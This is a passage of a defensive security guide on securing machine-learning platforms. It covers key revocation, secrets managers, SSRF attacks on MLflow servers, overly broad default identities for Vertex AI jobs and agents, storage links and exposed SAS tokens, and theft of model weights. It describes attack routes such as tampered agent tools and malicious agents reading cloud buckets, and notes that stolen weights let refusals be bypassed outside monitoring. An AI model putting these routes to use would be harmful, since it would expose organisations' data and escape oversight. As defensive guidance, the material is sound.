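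A software update does not revoke a key either. Zorz (2026) reported in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* that in November 2026 attackers used a flaw in Azure API Management, a service that handles traffic to an organisation's programs, to steal credentials that customers had stored there. Microsoft fixed the flaw a day after identifying it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Azure Flaw Exposed Customers' API Secrets*, the company warned customers that the fix did not cancel credentials already stolen.

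People put off revoking keys because something may stop working. If 12 of a firm's 40 scientists have pasted the same storage key into their notebooks, revoking it without warning interrupts their work and any nightly job that uses the key. Azure gives each storage account two keys, so the team can move everything to the second key, check that nothing still uses the first, and then replace the first. If there are signs that someone has stolen the key, the team should revoke it at once and accept the interruption.

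Revoking one key may not be enough. On 10 May the intruder used the AWS key to get an SSH key, and found the database password in a file on the bastion. Revoking only the AWS key would have left the intruder with two working credentials. For each key it revokes, the team has to work out which other credentials an intruder could have reached with it, and replace those too.

### Secrets managers and short-lived tokens

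After revoking the old keys, the team should store the new ones in a secrets manager, which Hawkins recommends for notebooks. This keeps the keys out of files and lets the team change each one in a single place.

Keeping credentials in a secrets manager doesn't protect them from an intruder who can act as a job that is allowed to read them. The cloud security company Orca Security demonstrated this on Azure Machine Learning with a test user who had access only to a workspace's storage account. The user altered a script that a scheduled job ran from that storage. On its next run, the job fetched a secret from the workspace's vault and printed it in a log, which the user could also read. Orca Security says Microsoft considered this intended behaviour, because Microsoft treats access to the storage as equivalent to access to the machine. Microsoft has since made jobs run from a saved copy of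 the script, so later changes in the storage don't affect existing jobs. An intruder who can submit a new job can still use it to fetch any secret that the job is allowed to read.

How much an intruder gets depends on how narrow the permissions are. On 29 May an intruder on a Marimo notebook found the token for the notebook's service account. The account could list and read the secrets stored in its cluster, which was managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. According to Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026), that one token exposed database passwords, AWS keys, an OpenAI key and SSH keys. A team that moves all its credentials into one store and lets every job read all of them may end up worse off, since an intruder no longer has to search for them.

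The permission should therefore cover only the secrets a particular job uses. After the September attack, Sysdig advised, among other things, ensuring that a notebook's credentials cannot be used to read the key to a bastion. The same restriction would have stopped the May intrusion at 19:26, before the intruder reached any other server.

The next step is to replace static keys with short-lived tokens wherever a service accepts them. In the May incident, a one-hour token taken when the credential search began at 18:24 would have expired before the intruder first used it at 19:26. The margin would have been small, though, and the intruder could have used the token sooner or returned to the notebook for another.

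Short-lived tokens offer little protection if an intruder can keep requesting new ones, which does not always require running code on the machine. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that in August 2026 attackers were stealing cloud credentials by sending requests through vulnerable MLflow servers. Tokens are also harder to use for long jobs. A training job that runs for three days has to renew its token many times, and a team whose software can't do this may give the token such a long lifetime that it is hardly safer than a static key. Some services accept only static keys, which have to stay in the secrets manager. When Surana studied Azure Machine Learning, for example, its links to file shares worked only with a stored credential. Where a team can switch to tokens, the switch achieves nothing until the old static key is revoked.

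| Credential | What a thief gets | For how long | What breaks when someone changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key in a notebook or file | The key, and everything it opens | Until someone revokes it | Every notebook, job and link with its own copy, until someone updates each one |
| Static key in a secrets manager | Nothing usable from the notebook file alone; the key itself if the intruder can act as a job that may read it | Until someone revokes it | Little, if programs request the key each time; programs that keep a copy in memory may fail until they restart |
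| Short-lived token | The permissions of the identity it belongs to | Minutes or hours, but longer if the intruder can request new tokens | Usually nothing, because programs renew it automatically; a job that cannot renew it stops |

Moving a key into a secrets manager, the second row of the table, makes it harder to steal but doesn't make it expire any sooner, so a thief who gets it can use it until the owner changes it. The team should therefore start with the third option for cloud storage and other services that support it, and use the secrets manager for the rest.

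### Keeping secrets out of logs

New credentials will end up in the same places as the old ones unless the team changes the code that records them. The safest method is to give the training script a list of the only settings it may record, such as the learning rate and the dataset name. A list of forbidden names is weaker because it catches a setting called "password" but misses a database address that contains a password. Notebooks need a separate measure, such as a program that clears saved output before a file enters the code repository.

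Masking, in which the logging software replaces a secret with asterisks, is useful but incomplete. Microsoft had begun to mask the storage key in one log, but Surana still found it in the settings files of other programs on the same machine. The user's token leaked because the web server logged full URLs, as web servers normally do. Masking also does not hinder an intruder who can run code and deliberately prints a secret, as Orca's test user did.

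To check the changes, the team can give a test job a fake password, make its database connection fail, and search the tracking server, the job log and the notebook for the password. It should repeat this test after major platform updates, since an update can add a program with its own log. If the team makes the changes only at the end of the clean-up, it also has to repeat the full scan, because the replacement keys may have leaked in the meantime.

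## Limiting the cloud identities of servers and jobs

Attackers can steal cloud credentials from a platform even after its team has removed every stored key. Its servers and jobs still need to read from storage, so they get temporary credentials from the metadata service, which gives them to any program on the machine. An attacker who controls a server or job therefore gets its cloud access. A secrets manager doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't store these credentials.

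An intruder can also get these credentials without running code on the machine. Many servers fetch web addresses for their users, for example to load an image or to notify another program of an event. If an intruder can make the server fetch an internal address and return the reply, they can read the credentials from anywhere. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

### The MLflow attacks of August 2026

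MLflow can notify another program when the model registry changes, for example when a new model version is added. A function for testing these notifications shows the user the other program's reply. MLflow has no login by default, so on many servers anyone who could connect could use this function to make the server send a request to an internal address, including the metadata service, and read the reply. According to Arghire, MLflow added a protection in version 3.10.0, but attackers could get around it.

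The flaw is CVE-2026-64849. The official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists 3.15.0 as the fixed version. Rapid7 (2026) says the flaw first appeared in version 3.3.0, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) lists every version before 3.15.0 as affected.

The flaw became public on 2 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), but MITRE's record of it appeared only on 17 August. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) reports that, within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number, the security company watchTowr saw attackers scanning the internet for MLflow servers and trying the flaw on cloud machines. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the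 flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and urged federal agencies to install the update within two weeks. A team that relied on a scanner that looks for CVE numbers thus had a few hours before the first attacks that watchTowr reported, compared with about 15 days for a team that heard of the flaw on 2 August.

The public evidence shows that attackers tried to steal credentials on a large scale, but not how often they succeeded. watchTowr said in a public statement that attackers were stealing credentials and secrets. However, its threat specialist Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily that the evidence came from the company's decoy servers, and described attempts to extract credentials. CISA's listing confirms that attackers use the flaw but names no victim. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* claims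 several confirmed incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to explore cloud accounts or mine cryptocurrency. This claim deserves little weight because the report names no victim, cites no incident report, and places the attack in a different MLflow function from the one in the official record.

The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. News reports mention MLflow's 60 million monthly downloads, but Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that download figures are a poor basis for an estimate. Many organisations don't have a complete list of their own MLflow servers.

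Mueller also pointed out that the damage depends on the permissions of the server's identity. The severity score is 9.3 whether the server can read one bucket or administer the whole cloud account. In the official record, CISA rates the flaw as easy to automate but its technical impact as only partial.

Updating to 3.15.0 fixes this flaw, but similar ones keep appearing, and restricting what machine identities can access limits the loss from those nobody has found yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the notifications of MLflow versions before 3.9.0, which let a logged-in user send requests to internal addresses. In April 2026 attackers exploited the same type of flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, within 13 hours of its disclosure, according to BeyondMachines. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a different route to cloud credentials in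 the LiteLLM gateways that Wiz scanned. An attacker could get past the login on hundreds of them with a made-up token, and a second flaw, open to anyone with a valid login, gave full control of the machine and access to its cloud credentials.

### What Google's default identities could read

Many organisations have never chosen the identities that their jobs use. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects. When a customer uses Vertex AI to run a training job or an AI agent (a program in which a language model decides on and carries out steps), the code runs on machines in a separate project that Google manages. The code still needs an identity that can reach the customer's data, so Google creates one for each type of service and gives it a standard set of permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and XM Cyber have both shown that an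 intruder could use these identities to read far more than the intruder's own permissions allowed.

In Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, the researchers started as a user who could create custom training jobs, which run whatever code the user supplies. Their job obtained the credentials of Google's default identity for custom code. With these they could create storage buckets in the project, read, write to or delete any of its buckets, and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. They could also list the project's other service accounts, Google's term for machine identities. Google fixed this problem and a second one reported in the study, which had exposed other teams' models and adapters.

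*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) reported the same identity in another part of the platform, on clusters running Ray, an open-source library that spreads computing over many machines. A user with Vertex AI's read-only Viewer role could open a terminal on the cluster's main machine through Google's web console and had full control of that machine. From there the user could obtain the identity's token and both read and write data in storage buckets and BigQuery. Google's 2024 fix had evidently not removed these permissions from the identity everywhere it was used.

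Both teams also studied the default identity for agents on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts them. In Shparaga and Hasson's attack, a user needed permission to update an existing agent but no storage permissions. The user added code to one of the agent's tools, and the code obtained the identity's token the next time anyone used the tool. The token gave read access to storage buckets, all the agents' chat sessions and the "memories" that agents keep between conversations.

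Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) started with a malicious agent that the organisation deploys itself, for instance because a developer found it ready-made on the internet. The agent could read everything in every bucket in the project, and the researchers used the same credentials to download restricted Google software images. Two teams reached the same identity from different starting points, so there is little doubt about what it could read. Nobody has published figures on how many customers keep sensitive data in the same project as an agent.

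A Google token is limited by its identity's permissions and by its scope, which determines the Google services it works with. An action has to be within both limits. The agents' tokens had a scope that included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default their identity had no permission to use these services. On the Ray clusters, the identity had permission to issue tokens for other accounts, but the scope of its own token prevented this. In each case only one limit blocked the action, and an administrator who gave the agents' identity access to company documents would remove the agents' limit without any warning.

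| Finding | Starting access | What the default identity could reach | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom jobs (Unit 42, 2024) | Permission to create custom jobs | All buckets and BigQuery tables in the project | Fixed |
| Ray clusters (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) | Read-only Viewer role | Buckets, BigQuery data and logs, with permission to write | Working as intended; passed to the product team |
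| Agents (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) | Permission to update an agent | Buckets, chat sessions and agents' memories | Working as intended; passed to the product team |
| Agents (Unit 42, 2026) | A malicious agent that the customer deploys | All buckets in the project | Revised documentation; advice to replace the default identity |

Google has also changed the process for deploying agents since Unit 42's tests, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. It assured Unit 42 that the agents' identity could not alter the images from which Google builds other customers' agents. Being able to alter them would have been a much larger problem. When Shparaga and Hasson published XM Cyber's findings, the problems had no fix, and the product team had not yet decided whether one was necessary.

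### Who is responsible for broad defaults

The practical argument for broad defaults is that a new service has to work, and Google can't know which buckets a customer's jobs will need. If the first job fails for lack of access, a hurried administrator may well grant too much anyway. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility* makes Google responsible for securing the infrastructure and providing controls, and customers responsible for using those controls to protect their data, code and models. One of the controls is the option to replace the default identity.

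There is also a technical argument that permission to submit a job amounts to permission to use the job's identity. Microsoft took a similar position when Orca Security reported that a user with storage access could obtain secrets through a scheduled job. On this view, the customer is at fault for giving the permission to someone they didn't trust.

Unit 42 calls broad default permissions for agents "a dangerous security flaw by design". Google creates the agent's identity, chooses its permissions and runs the machine, and customers who don't change the settings get the broad permissions. Customers could not edit the scope of the agents' tokens. They also could not always replace the identity. An undated answer on Google's developer forum, *Credential error during agent builder deployment*, says customers cannot choose another account for deploying agents, although Google's later documentation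 offers that choice.

Briefly's *Google Vertex AI security permissions could amplify insider threats*, an extract from press coverage in January 2026, includes one commentator's more pessimistic view that customers could do little except narrow access and put barriers between systems, and that this might cost too much to be worthwhile. That seems overstated. Running separate clusters for each team is expensive, but creating a narrower identity mostly takes staff time.

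The technical argument holds for custom jobs, where everyone knows that the user supplies the code, but not for the Ray clusters. An administrator who gives someone a role called Viewer has not agreed to let them run code, and has no reason to suspect that the role allows it. Google should change that behaviour whatever its documentation says. For jobs and agents, only the customer knows which data each one needs, but Google could ask for a list of buckets during set-up instead of granting access to all of them. It already uses a narrower default for the machines that answer prediction requests. Their account can read the model files supplied to them, and Google Cloud tells customers not to rely on it for anything else.

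### How to narrow an identity

The team first lists the platform's machine identities and the servers, notebooks, jobs and endpoints that use each one. It then compares each identity's permissions with those the identity used over a recent period, such as 90 days. The cloud provider's audit logs show which permissions were used only if data access logging was already on, as Hawkins and Thompson advise for Vertex AI. If it wasn't, the team has to switch it on and wait for enough logs to collect.

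The logs show what an identity used, which may not be what it needs. A job that runs once a year may be missing from them, and another may read a bucket only because of an outdated line in a script. The team should review the results with the jobs' owners. It should also investigate any use that nobody can explain, because an intruder's requests appear under the same identity as legitimate ones.

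The team then creates a custom identity for each project and gives it the permissions that remain on the list, for named buckets only. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than customers need, and suggests building custom ones. Its example is a role that lets a program request predictions from an endpoint but not change the endpoint. (Google's newer documentation uses the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform for what was Vertex AI.)

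According to Google Cloud, training jobs run under the default identity unless a custom one replaces it, so a job submitted without the custom identity still has the default one's permissions. An administrator can prevent this with a setting that makes Google Cloud run every workload on a given resource under the custom identity. Users should have permission to attach only their own project's identity, so that they can't choose a more powerful one for their jobs.

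Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes a choice between running agents under the default identity, another service account, or a separate identity for each agent. Agents that share a service account also share all of its permissions. Google recommends separate identities, which were still a preview feature. According to Google, nobody can impersonate such an identity or create a long-lived key for it. However, in another version of the guidance, written under the Vertex AI name, Google recommends them only for test environments. A team should check their current status before using them in production.

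Unit 42 recommends keeping development and testing apart from production. On Google Cloud, putting them in a separate project from production limits the exposure if someone forgets to replace an experiment's default identity. That identity can reach everything in its own project, so the experiment can read little if the project holds no sensitive data. Shparaga and Hasson add that customers should review who has the Viewer role wherever Ray clusters run, and restrict who can update agents.

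A job that loses a permission it needs will fail, so the team should first test the new identity on a copy of the job. If the copy fails, the team can add the missing permission. Going back to the old role would be quicker, but broad roles tend to remain in place because teams do this.

Restricting the metadata service makes the credentials harder to obtain. On AWS, an administrator can require the newer version of the service, which gives credentials only to programs that first request a session token. An outsider who tricks a server into fetching an address often can't make it request the token. Rescana recommends the newer version because it prevents some attacks of the type seen in August. It doesn't hinder an intruder's code on the machine itself, which can request a token like any other program. A machine that never uses cloud services should have no cloud identity. If several containers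 share a machine, a firewall rule can block the metadata service for those that don't need it.

Customers may be unable to change these settings on machines that the provider manages, so narrow permissions matter more there. The restriction on network addresses that Hawkins suggests for AWS keys can also help, and is easier to apply to a server than to people because a server normally makes its requests from the same few addresses.

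The tracking server also needs a login. According to Rapid7, an attacker needed valid credentials to use the August flaw when MLflow's built-in login was on. But a login on an old version may protect less than it appears to. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* describes a flaw that left some functions open even with the login on, so an outsider could list, submit and cancel jobs without a password. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.10.0 in February 2026, but the CVE entry appeared only in May, and CrowdSec recorded the first attack on 20 July. Over 17 days it counted 352 signs of attack from 129 addresses. CrowdSec classified 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure and only 5% as aimed at stealing data, which suggests that most of these attackers wanted the server's computing power and connections.

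Since a login can fail in this way, the tracking server should also be off the public internet. CrowdSec recommends putting it behind a VPN (a private connection to the company network) or a separate login service that checks every request before it reaches MLflow. Either measure would have kept the strangers who scanned for MLflow servers in August from reaching the vulnerable function. An intruder already on the company network or with a stolen VPN login can still reach the server, and how much they can take then depends on the permissions of the server's cloud identity.

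### The invented firm's machine identities

The invented firm runs MLflow 3.12 in its own cloud account. The administrator lists its machine identities and finds only one, shared by the tracking server, the data preparation job, the training jobs and the endpoint. This identity can read and write all three buckets. The firm created it at the same time as the scientists' shared role and for the same reason.

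According to the logs for the past 90 days, the tracking server used only the bucket of model files. The preparation job read raw data and wrote training data. The training jobs read training data and the language model. They never wrote to a bucket, because they passed their finished models to the tracking server. Two of the training jobs also read the raw data. The scientist who owns them explains that an old script still points to the wrong folder, so the administrator has the script corrected instead of granting the permission. Another scientist mentions a yearly job that makes comparisons with discarded models and last ran seven months ago. It will get temporary access when it next runs.

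The 40 scientists work on five projects, each with an equal share of the training data. The administrator replaces the single identity with eight: one for the tracking server, one for data preparation, one for the endpoint and one for each project's training jobs.

| Machine identity | Could read before | Can read now |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking server | 14.8 TB | 2 TB of model files |
| Data preparation | 14.8 TB | 12 TB of raw data |
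| Training jobs of one project | 14.8 TB | 0.16 TB of training data and the 14 GB language model |
| Endpoint | 14.8 TB | The 14 GB language model and its 30 adapters |

An intruder who takes over a training job can now read about 0.17 TB of storage, or 1.2% of the earlier amount. But the job also has a login to the tracking server, and by default that login can read every registered model. Unless the administrator limits the login to the project's own models, the intruder can download other projects' adapters through the server.

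The tracking server's identity can no longer access 86% of the firm's data, but it can still read the language model because the server fetches model files for its users. The administrator can't narrow its access much further without changing how the scientists download models, so keeping intruders off this server matters most. The server already required a login, and its version, 3.12, includes the fix for the flaw that CrowdSec described. Someone without a login could not have used the August flaw on it, but an intruder with one of the 40 scientists' logins might have. The server had a public address so that people could work from home. The administrator updates it to a version with the August fix, requires the newer type of request to the metadata service, and moves the server behind the firm's VPN.

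To check the result, the administrator puts the marker files back in the buckets and runs a small job under each new training identity. Each job should be able to open only the markers in its own project's folders. The tracking server's login page should no longer load from a computer outside the network.

A stolen scientist's login still opens all 14.8 TB, because the scientists have kept their shared role.

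## Separating the platform from the data lake

A datastore link can give a data scientist access to storage for which they have no permissions of their own. Microsoft says that links in Azure Machine Learning help teams find useful data and let them leave connection details out of their scripts. An intruder with a scientist's login also gets a list of the connected stores and a working way into them.

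Microsoft notes that users with their own access to the storage can open it without a link, so an administrator has to check both the links and the users' permissions on the storage.

### Links that store a key

A link with a stored key gives its users the key's permissions. In Azure Machine Learning, the stored credential can be an account key, a service account's login or a shared access signature (SAS) token. A SAS token is a signed string in a web address that gives access to storage, and it can be limited to reading a single file. An account key gives access to the entire storage account, so a link that a team created for one folder can expose everything else in the account.

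The intruder can also retrieve the key and use it elsewhere, because the standard role for data scientists permits this. Users with the Reader role may still be able to retrieve it too. NetSPI reported that Microsoft had removed that access, but a Microsoft page still says that Readers can access the credentials. An administrator can check by trying to retrieve the key from a test account with the Reader role.

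Databricks, a platform for data processing and machine learning, introduced mounts so that users unfamiliar with cloud storage could work with it like an ordinary folder. If a mount uses AWS keys, all users can read and write everything in the bucket. Databricks has deprecated mounts and new accounts don't have them, but older workspaces may still depend on them.

Stored keys are also tedious to replace, which gives teams a reason to leave old ones in place. Microsoft's *Regenerate storage account access keys* explains that after changing a key, a team has to find and re-register every datastore link that uses the account.

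### Links that pass on the user's identity

An identity-based link contains no key to steal, and a thief with a scientist's login can use it to read whatever data that scientist can read.

How much this helps depends on the scientist's roles on the storage account. A role that covers the whole account still lets an attacker with one stolen login read every project's data there. The administrator also has to disable the account's keys. Azure then rejects all requests that use them, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*. Microsoft lists several functions that need extra roles once a workspace switches to this design, and it doesn't yet support one way of packaging models.

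Some requests run under an identity other than the user's. Microsoft says that jobs always read data under the machine's identity in the older version of Azure's programming tools, while the job's settings determine the identity in the newer version. An intruder may therefore be able to choose whichever identity can read more. Dataset previews can also run under the workspace's own identity, so an administrator should check whether a user with no storage role can see rows in a preview.

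AWS added a similar option to SageMaker Studio, its web workspace for data scientists (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation*, 2025). Administrators can grant access to data by user and trace actions in Studio back to a person. However, Studio uses the person's identity in addition to the permissions of the notebook's role (AWS, *Trusted identity propagation architecture and compatibility*). If that role can read every bucket, the team has to narrow the role's permissions too.

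Training jobs can keep running under a user's identity after the user signs out. The default limit is 7 days, and administrators can extend it to 90, according to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation with Amazon SageMaker Studio*. After a theft, the team therefore has to look for jobs the intruder left running.

Databricks recommends replacing mounts with "external locations". Microsoft's *Manage external locations* describes how administrators grant users or groups permission to read or write files in each location. The location still relies on a stored credential, but the platform checks the user's permissions before using that credential.

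| Link | What a stolen login can read |
|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning, stored account key | The whole storage account; the thief can also copy the key |
| Azure Machine Learning, identity-based | What the scientist's storage roles allow, or the machine's roles if a job uses its identity |
| Databricks, mount with AWS keys | The whole bucket, with permission to change it |
| Databricks, external location | The locations granted to the user or the user's groups |
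| SageMaker Studio, user's identity passed on | The data granted to the user or the user's groups, plus anything the notebook's role can read |

### The exposure of 38 TB at Microsoft

In July 2020, researchers in Microsoft's AI division published image recognition models on GitHub with a download URL. The URL contained a SAS token that gave access to the entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

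The token also let its holder overwrite and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions that ran malicious code on users' computers. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to October 2051.

Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, almost three years after its publication. The 38 TB figure comes from Wiz's scan. Microsoft (2023) gave no total and said the exposure included no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported that anyone else had used the token, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because Azure logs such use in detail only if the account's owner has turned on logging.

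An administrator could not have found the token by looking at the storage account. Wiz explains that the user's browser creates this type of token with the account key, so Azure has no record of it and the account still appears private. Microsoft's scanner had found the token on GitHub, but Microsoft had wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed that fault and extended its GitHub detection to cover any SAS token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. It recommends a lifetime of an hour or less.

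Microsoft said the token feature had no security flaw, while Wiz advised against using such tokens to share files outside a company. Both can be right, because the feature worked as designed but the design makes mistakes hard to notice. Wiz also recommended a separate storage account for files meant for outsiders. With a separate account, the same mistake would have exposed mainly files that were already public, although outsiders could still have altered them.

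### Copies outside the original dataset

Restricting access to the original data doesn't protect the copies that normal work produces. According to Microsoft, an Azure Machine Learning workspace's default storage account holds uploaded data, snapshots of job code and a cache of pipeline data. Someone who can read this account can read the cached records without any permission on the data lake they came from. A job can also download its input to the machine it runs on. Creating a "data asset" in a workspace, however, doesn't copy the data, because the asset is only a named reference to it.

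Databricks has a shared storage area, the DBFS root, that every user of a workspace can read. Databricks warns that tables created in its older catalogue go there by default. A scientist who extracts a few thousand patient records from a restricted dataset and saves them as a table without choosing a location may therefore give every user of the workspace access to them.

Even a model's files can contain rows of data. MLflow lets a scientist save an example of the model's input with the model, and the sample code in MLflow's *Model Signatures and Input Examples* uses the first row of the training data. In a bank, that row could be a real customer's payment. Databricks' automatic logging doesn't save input examples unless a scientist turns that option on. Notebooks collect rows more easily, because their saved output includes any part of a table that a scientist displays.

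Many teams also keep a feature store, a database of values, such as a customer's average payment over the past month, that are calculated from raw data for use in several models. Removing names from it may not make it anonymous. If it still contains customer numbers, a thief who also has the customer list can use them to identify the customers.

Search indexes for chatbots are another common copy of the data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. Hawkins and Thompson warn that companies rushing to adopt AI have given such systems direct access to highly sensitive data. To build the index, a team usually splits the documents into passages and stores the text with numbers that represent its meaning. If the index doesn't also store and check each document's permissions, a personnel file that three people may open becomes readable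 to anyone who can query the index. When someone deletes the original file, its passages stay in the index until the team updates it.

### Records that show where the data is

The platform's own records can help an intruder who can open thousands of files work out which ones matter. MLflow can record the name, source and columns of the dataset used in a run, along with statistics such as the number of rows, and it shows these in its web interface. An intruder can start with the model in production, find the run that trained it and read where its data is stored. Column names such as "diagnosis" or "card_number" indicate what the data contains before the intruder downloads anything.

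The source field can contain a credential. One of MLflow's examples gives a database address that includes a user name and password. A scientist who copied that pattern would store the real password in the run's record.

Other products create similar records. Snowflake's *ML Lineage* describes how its data platform can automatically record which data trained a model. Feast, an open-source feature store, can log its training tables in MLflow.

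Most organisations should keep these records but limit who can read them, which MLflow doesn't do by default. Teams need the records to repeat a training run, and after a theft the records can show which models used the stolen data. A team can also record a dataset's catalogue number instead of its storage address, and keep the addresses in a catalogue with its own permissions, though scientists then need an extra step to find old data.

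### Controls and what they cost

Setting permissions on each project's folders limits what an attacker can open with a stolen login. Microsoft says Azure's data lake storage supports access lists on individual folders, and AWS's *Connect Studio JupyterLab notebooks to Amazon S3 Access Grants* describes permissions for named users and groups on particular storage locations. The main requirement is staff time, because someone has to approve new members, remove people who leave a project and decide who owns data that two projects share. If nobody does this, permissions accumulate until everyone can read everything again.

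Raw and training data should be in separate storage accounts, because an account key bypasses folder permissions. Only the job that prepares training data then needs access to both. Separating them gives the team more accounts to configure and log, and existing scripts will fail until someone changes their paths.

Moving old workloads is often the largest expense. Databricks warns that jobs and notebooks that still use mounts will fail when an administrator disables mounts, and it offers scripts that look for remaining use. The change takes up to 20 minutes to apply, and machines already running keep their access until someone restarts them. The old data also stays in storage, so the team has to delete it separately.

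Removing personal data before training reduces the harm if the other controls fail to stop a theft. A fraud model rarely needs customers' names, and a random code can replace an account number if the key to the codes is stored elsewhere. But a postcode, birth date and list of purchases may still identify someone, and removing those too could make the model less accurate. Names in free text, such as notes from a call centre, are hard to remove completely.

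A private network path blocks connections to storage from the public internet. Like the address restriction that Hawkins suggests for AWS keys, it stops outsiders but not an intruder inside the network. It also complicates normal work. Microsoft says that Azure Machine Learning's web interface reaches storage through a Microsoft service whose address changes often, so an administrator can't simply add it to a list of permitted addresses. Microsoft also says that the workspace's identity needs an extra role on the private connection.

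Caches, extracts and old versions of training data can have an expiry date, after which the storage service deletes them. Rebuilding a deleted cache only takes time, but deleting an old training set may make it impossible to repeat an experiment or explain a past decision. Regulated organisations may therefore have to keep some versions in an archive that few people can open.

### The case for broad access

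Many researchers object that they can't explore data they aren't allowed to see. Useful patterns often turn up in tables that nobody expected to matter, and researchers can't easily justify requesting a table they haven't seen. If approval takes two weeks, people may avoid the process by keeping private copies, which are harder to protect than the original.

This is a good argument for letting scientists see what data exists. A catalogue can show them each table's columns, size and owner without showing any rows. It would also help an intruder choose which table to target, but the intruder would still need permission to open that table.

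A masked sample, in which random codes or invented values replace personal details, lets a scientist test an idea on a few thousand rows. Samples this small often miss rare events. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 5,000 will contain no fraud about 61% of the time. Masking can also remove the pattern the scientist is looking for.

Scientists who need the full data can get a temporary grant. Databricks says a related function gives outside programs temporary storage credentials limited to particular data. If 40 scientists each need the raw data for two weeks a year and the grants are spread evenly, an average of 1.5 logins can open it at any time, compared with 40 under permanent access. An intruder who steals one of those logins at random has about a 4% chance of getting one that can open the data that day. An intruder who stays unnoticed can wait for the next grant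 or request one in the scientist's name, so the person who approves grants should confirm each request with the scientist by phone or in person.

Temporary grants seem to me enough for most teams, as long as approval takes hours instead of weeks. A small group that only does exploration may need permanent access. It could work on separate machines that can't send files out of the network, which would protect the data better than giving everyone the same access.

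### The invented firm's datasets

At the invented firm, an attacker who steals a scientist's login can still open 12.8 TB of datasets (12 TB of raw data and 0.8 TB of training data). The administrator replaces the scientists' shared role with a separate role for each of the five projects. The new roles give no access to raw data, which scientists can now open only with a temporary grant.

Each project has 160 GB of training data, made up of four quarterly versions of one 40 GB dataset. The administrator leaves the current version in the project's folder and moves the other three to an archive, which also requires a temporary grant to access. The project's training jobs lose access to the old versions too.

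| Stolen login | Datasets it could open before | Datasets it can open now |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 12.8 TB | 40 GB |
| Five scientists, one from each project | 12.8 TB | 200 GB |
| One scientist with a grant for the raw data | 12.8 TB | 12.04 TB until the grant expires |

Exposure falls by 99.7% for most logins. The administrator again uses marker files to confirm that a test account from one project can't open the other projects' folders.

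Like the total in the firm's access map, this percentage measures the volume of data rather than the harm its theft would cause. Suppose the folder for a project that predicts the cost of medical claims includes a table of the names and diagnoses of 100,000 people. At 200 bytes per person, the table is 20 MB, or 0.05% of the project's 40 GB. A thief who steals only that table could do more damage than one who copies terabytes of machine readings from the raw data. The firm should rate each dataset by the harm its theft would cause, and start by replacing the names in this table with codes.

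The 40 GB also doesn't include data rows stored with models. All 40 scientists can still read the 2 TB of model files, so anyone with a login from any project can open an input example that a scientist on the medical project saved with a model.

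## Protecting registered models and their weights

At the invented firm, a thief with any scientist's login can still read all 2 TB of model files. Taking them requires little skill, because data scientists routinely download models to test, compare or move to another platform. Vertex AI has an export function on a registered model's page that writes the model to a storage bucket, as Unit 42 showed in *ModeLeak*. IBM's testers also copied models from SageMaker, MLflow and Azure Machine Learning using functions meant for users.

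### Copying a model and imitating it

Someone who can't access the weight files can try to imitate a model from its answers, as academic researchers did on BigML. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks of this kind. Researchers have recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier and the exact final layer of a language model, but imitations of whole language models usually perform much worse than the originals.

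Limiting the number of queries per account hinders someone trying to imitate a model from its answers, because imitation takes a great many queries, but it doesn't hinder a thief who copies the weight files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds that a model's refusals may make its dangerous abilities hard to imitate. Someone who has the weights can soon get past those refusals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that a thief could run stolen weights on machines beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards.

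### Where the weights can be copied

Weights usually exist in at least four places: the registry, the artifact store, the machine that serves the model and the training job's checkpoints. The serving machine has one copy in memory and often another on disk.

A long training run saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste days of computing. A checkpoint from near the end of the run may be almost as good as the finished model. Checkpoints rarely appear in the registry, so restrictions on registered models don't cover them, and teams tend to forget them once the run has succeeded.

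An administrator who blocks downloads in the registry therefore still has to restrict access to the storage bucket, find the checkpoints and protect the serving machine. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that one less secure copy is enough for a theft, even if the rest of the system is well protected. It advised companies to keep weights in a few centrally managed places and to search their networks for other copies, such as one a researcher made on a separate server for an experiment.

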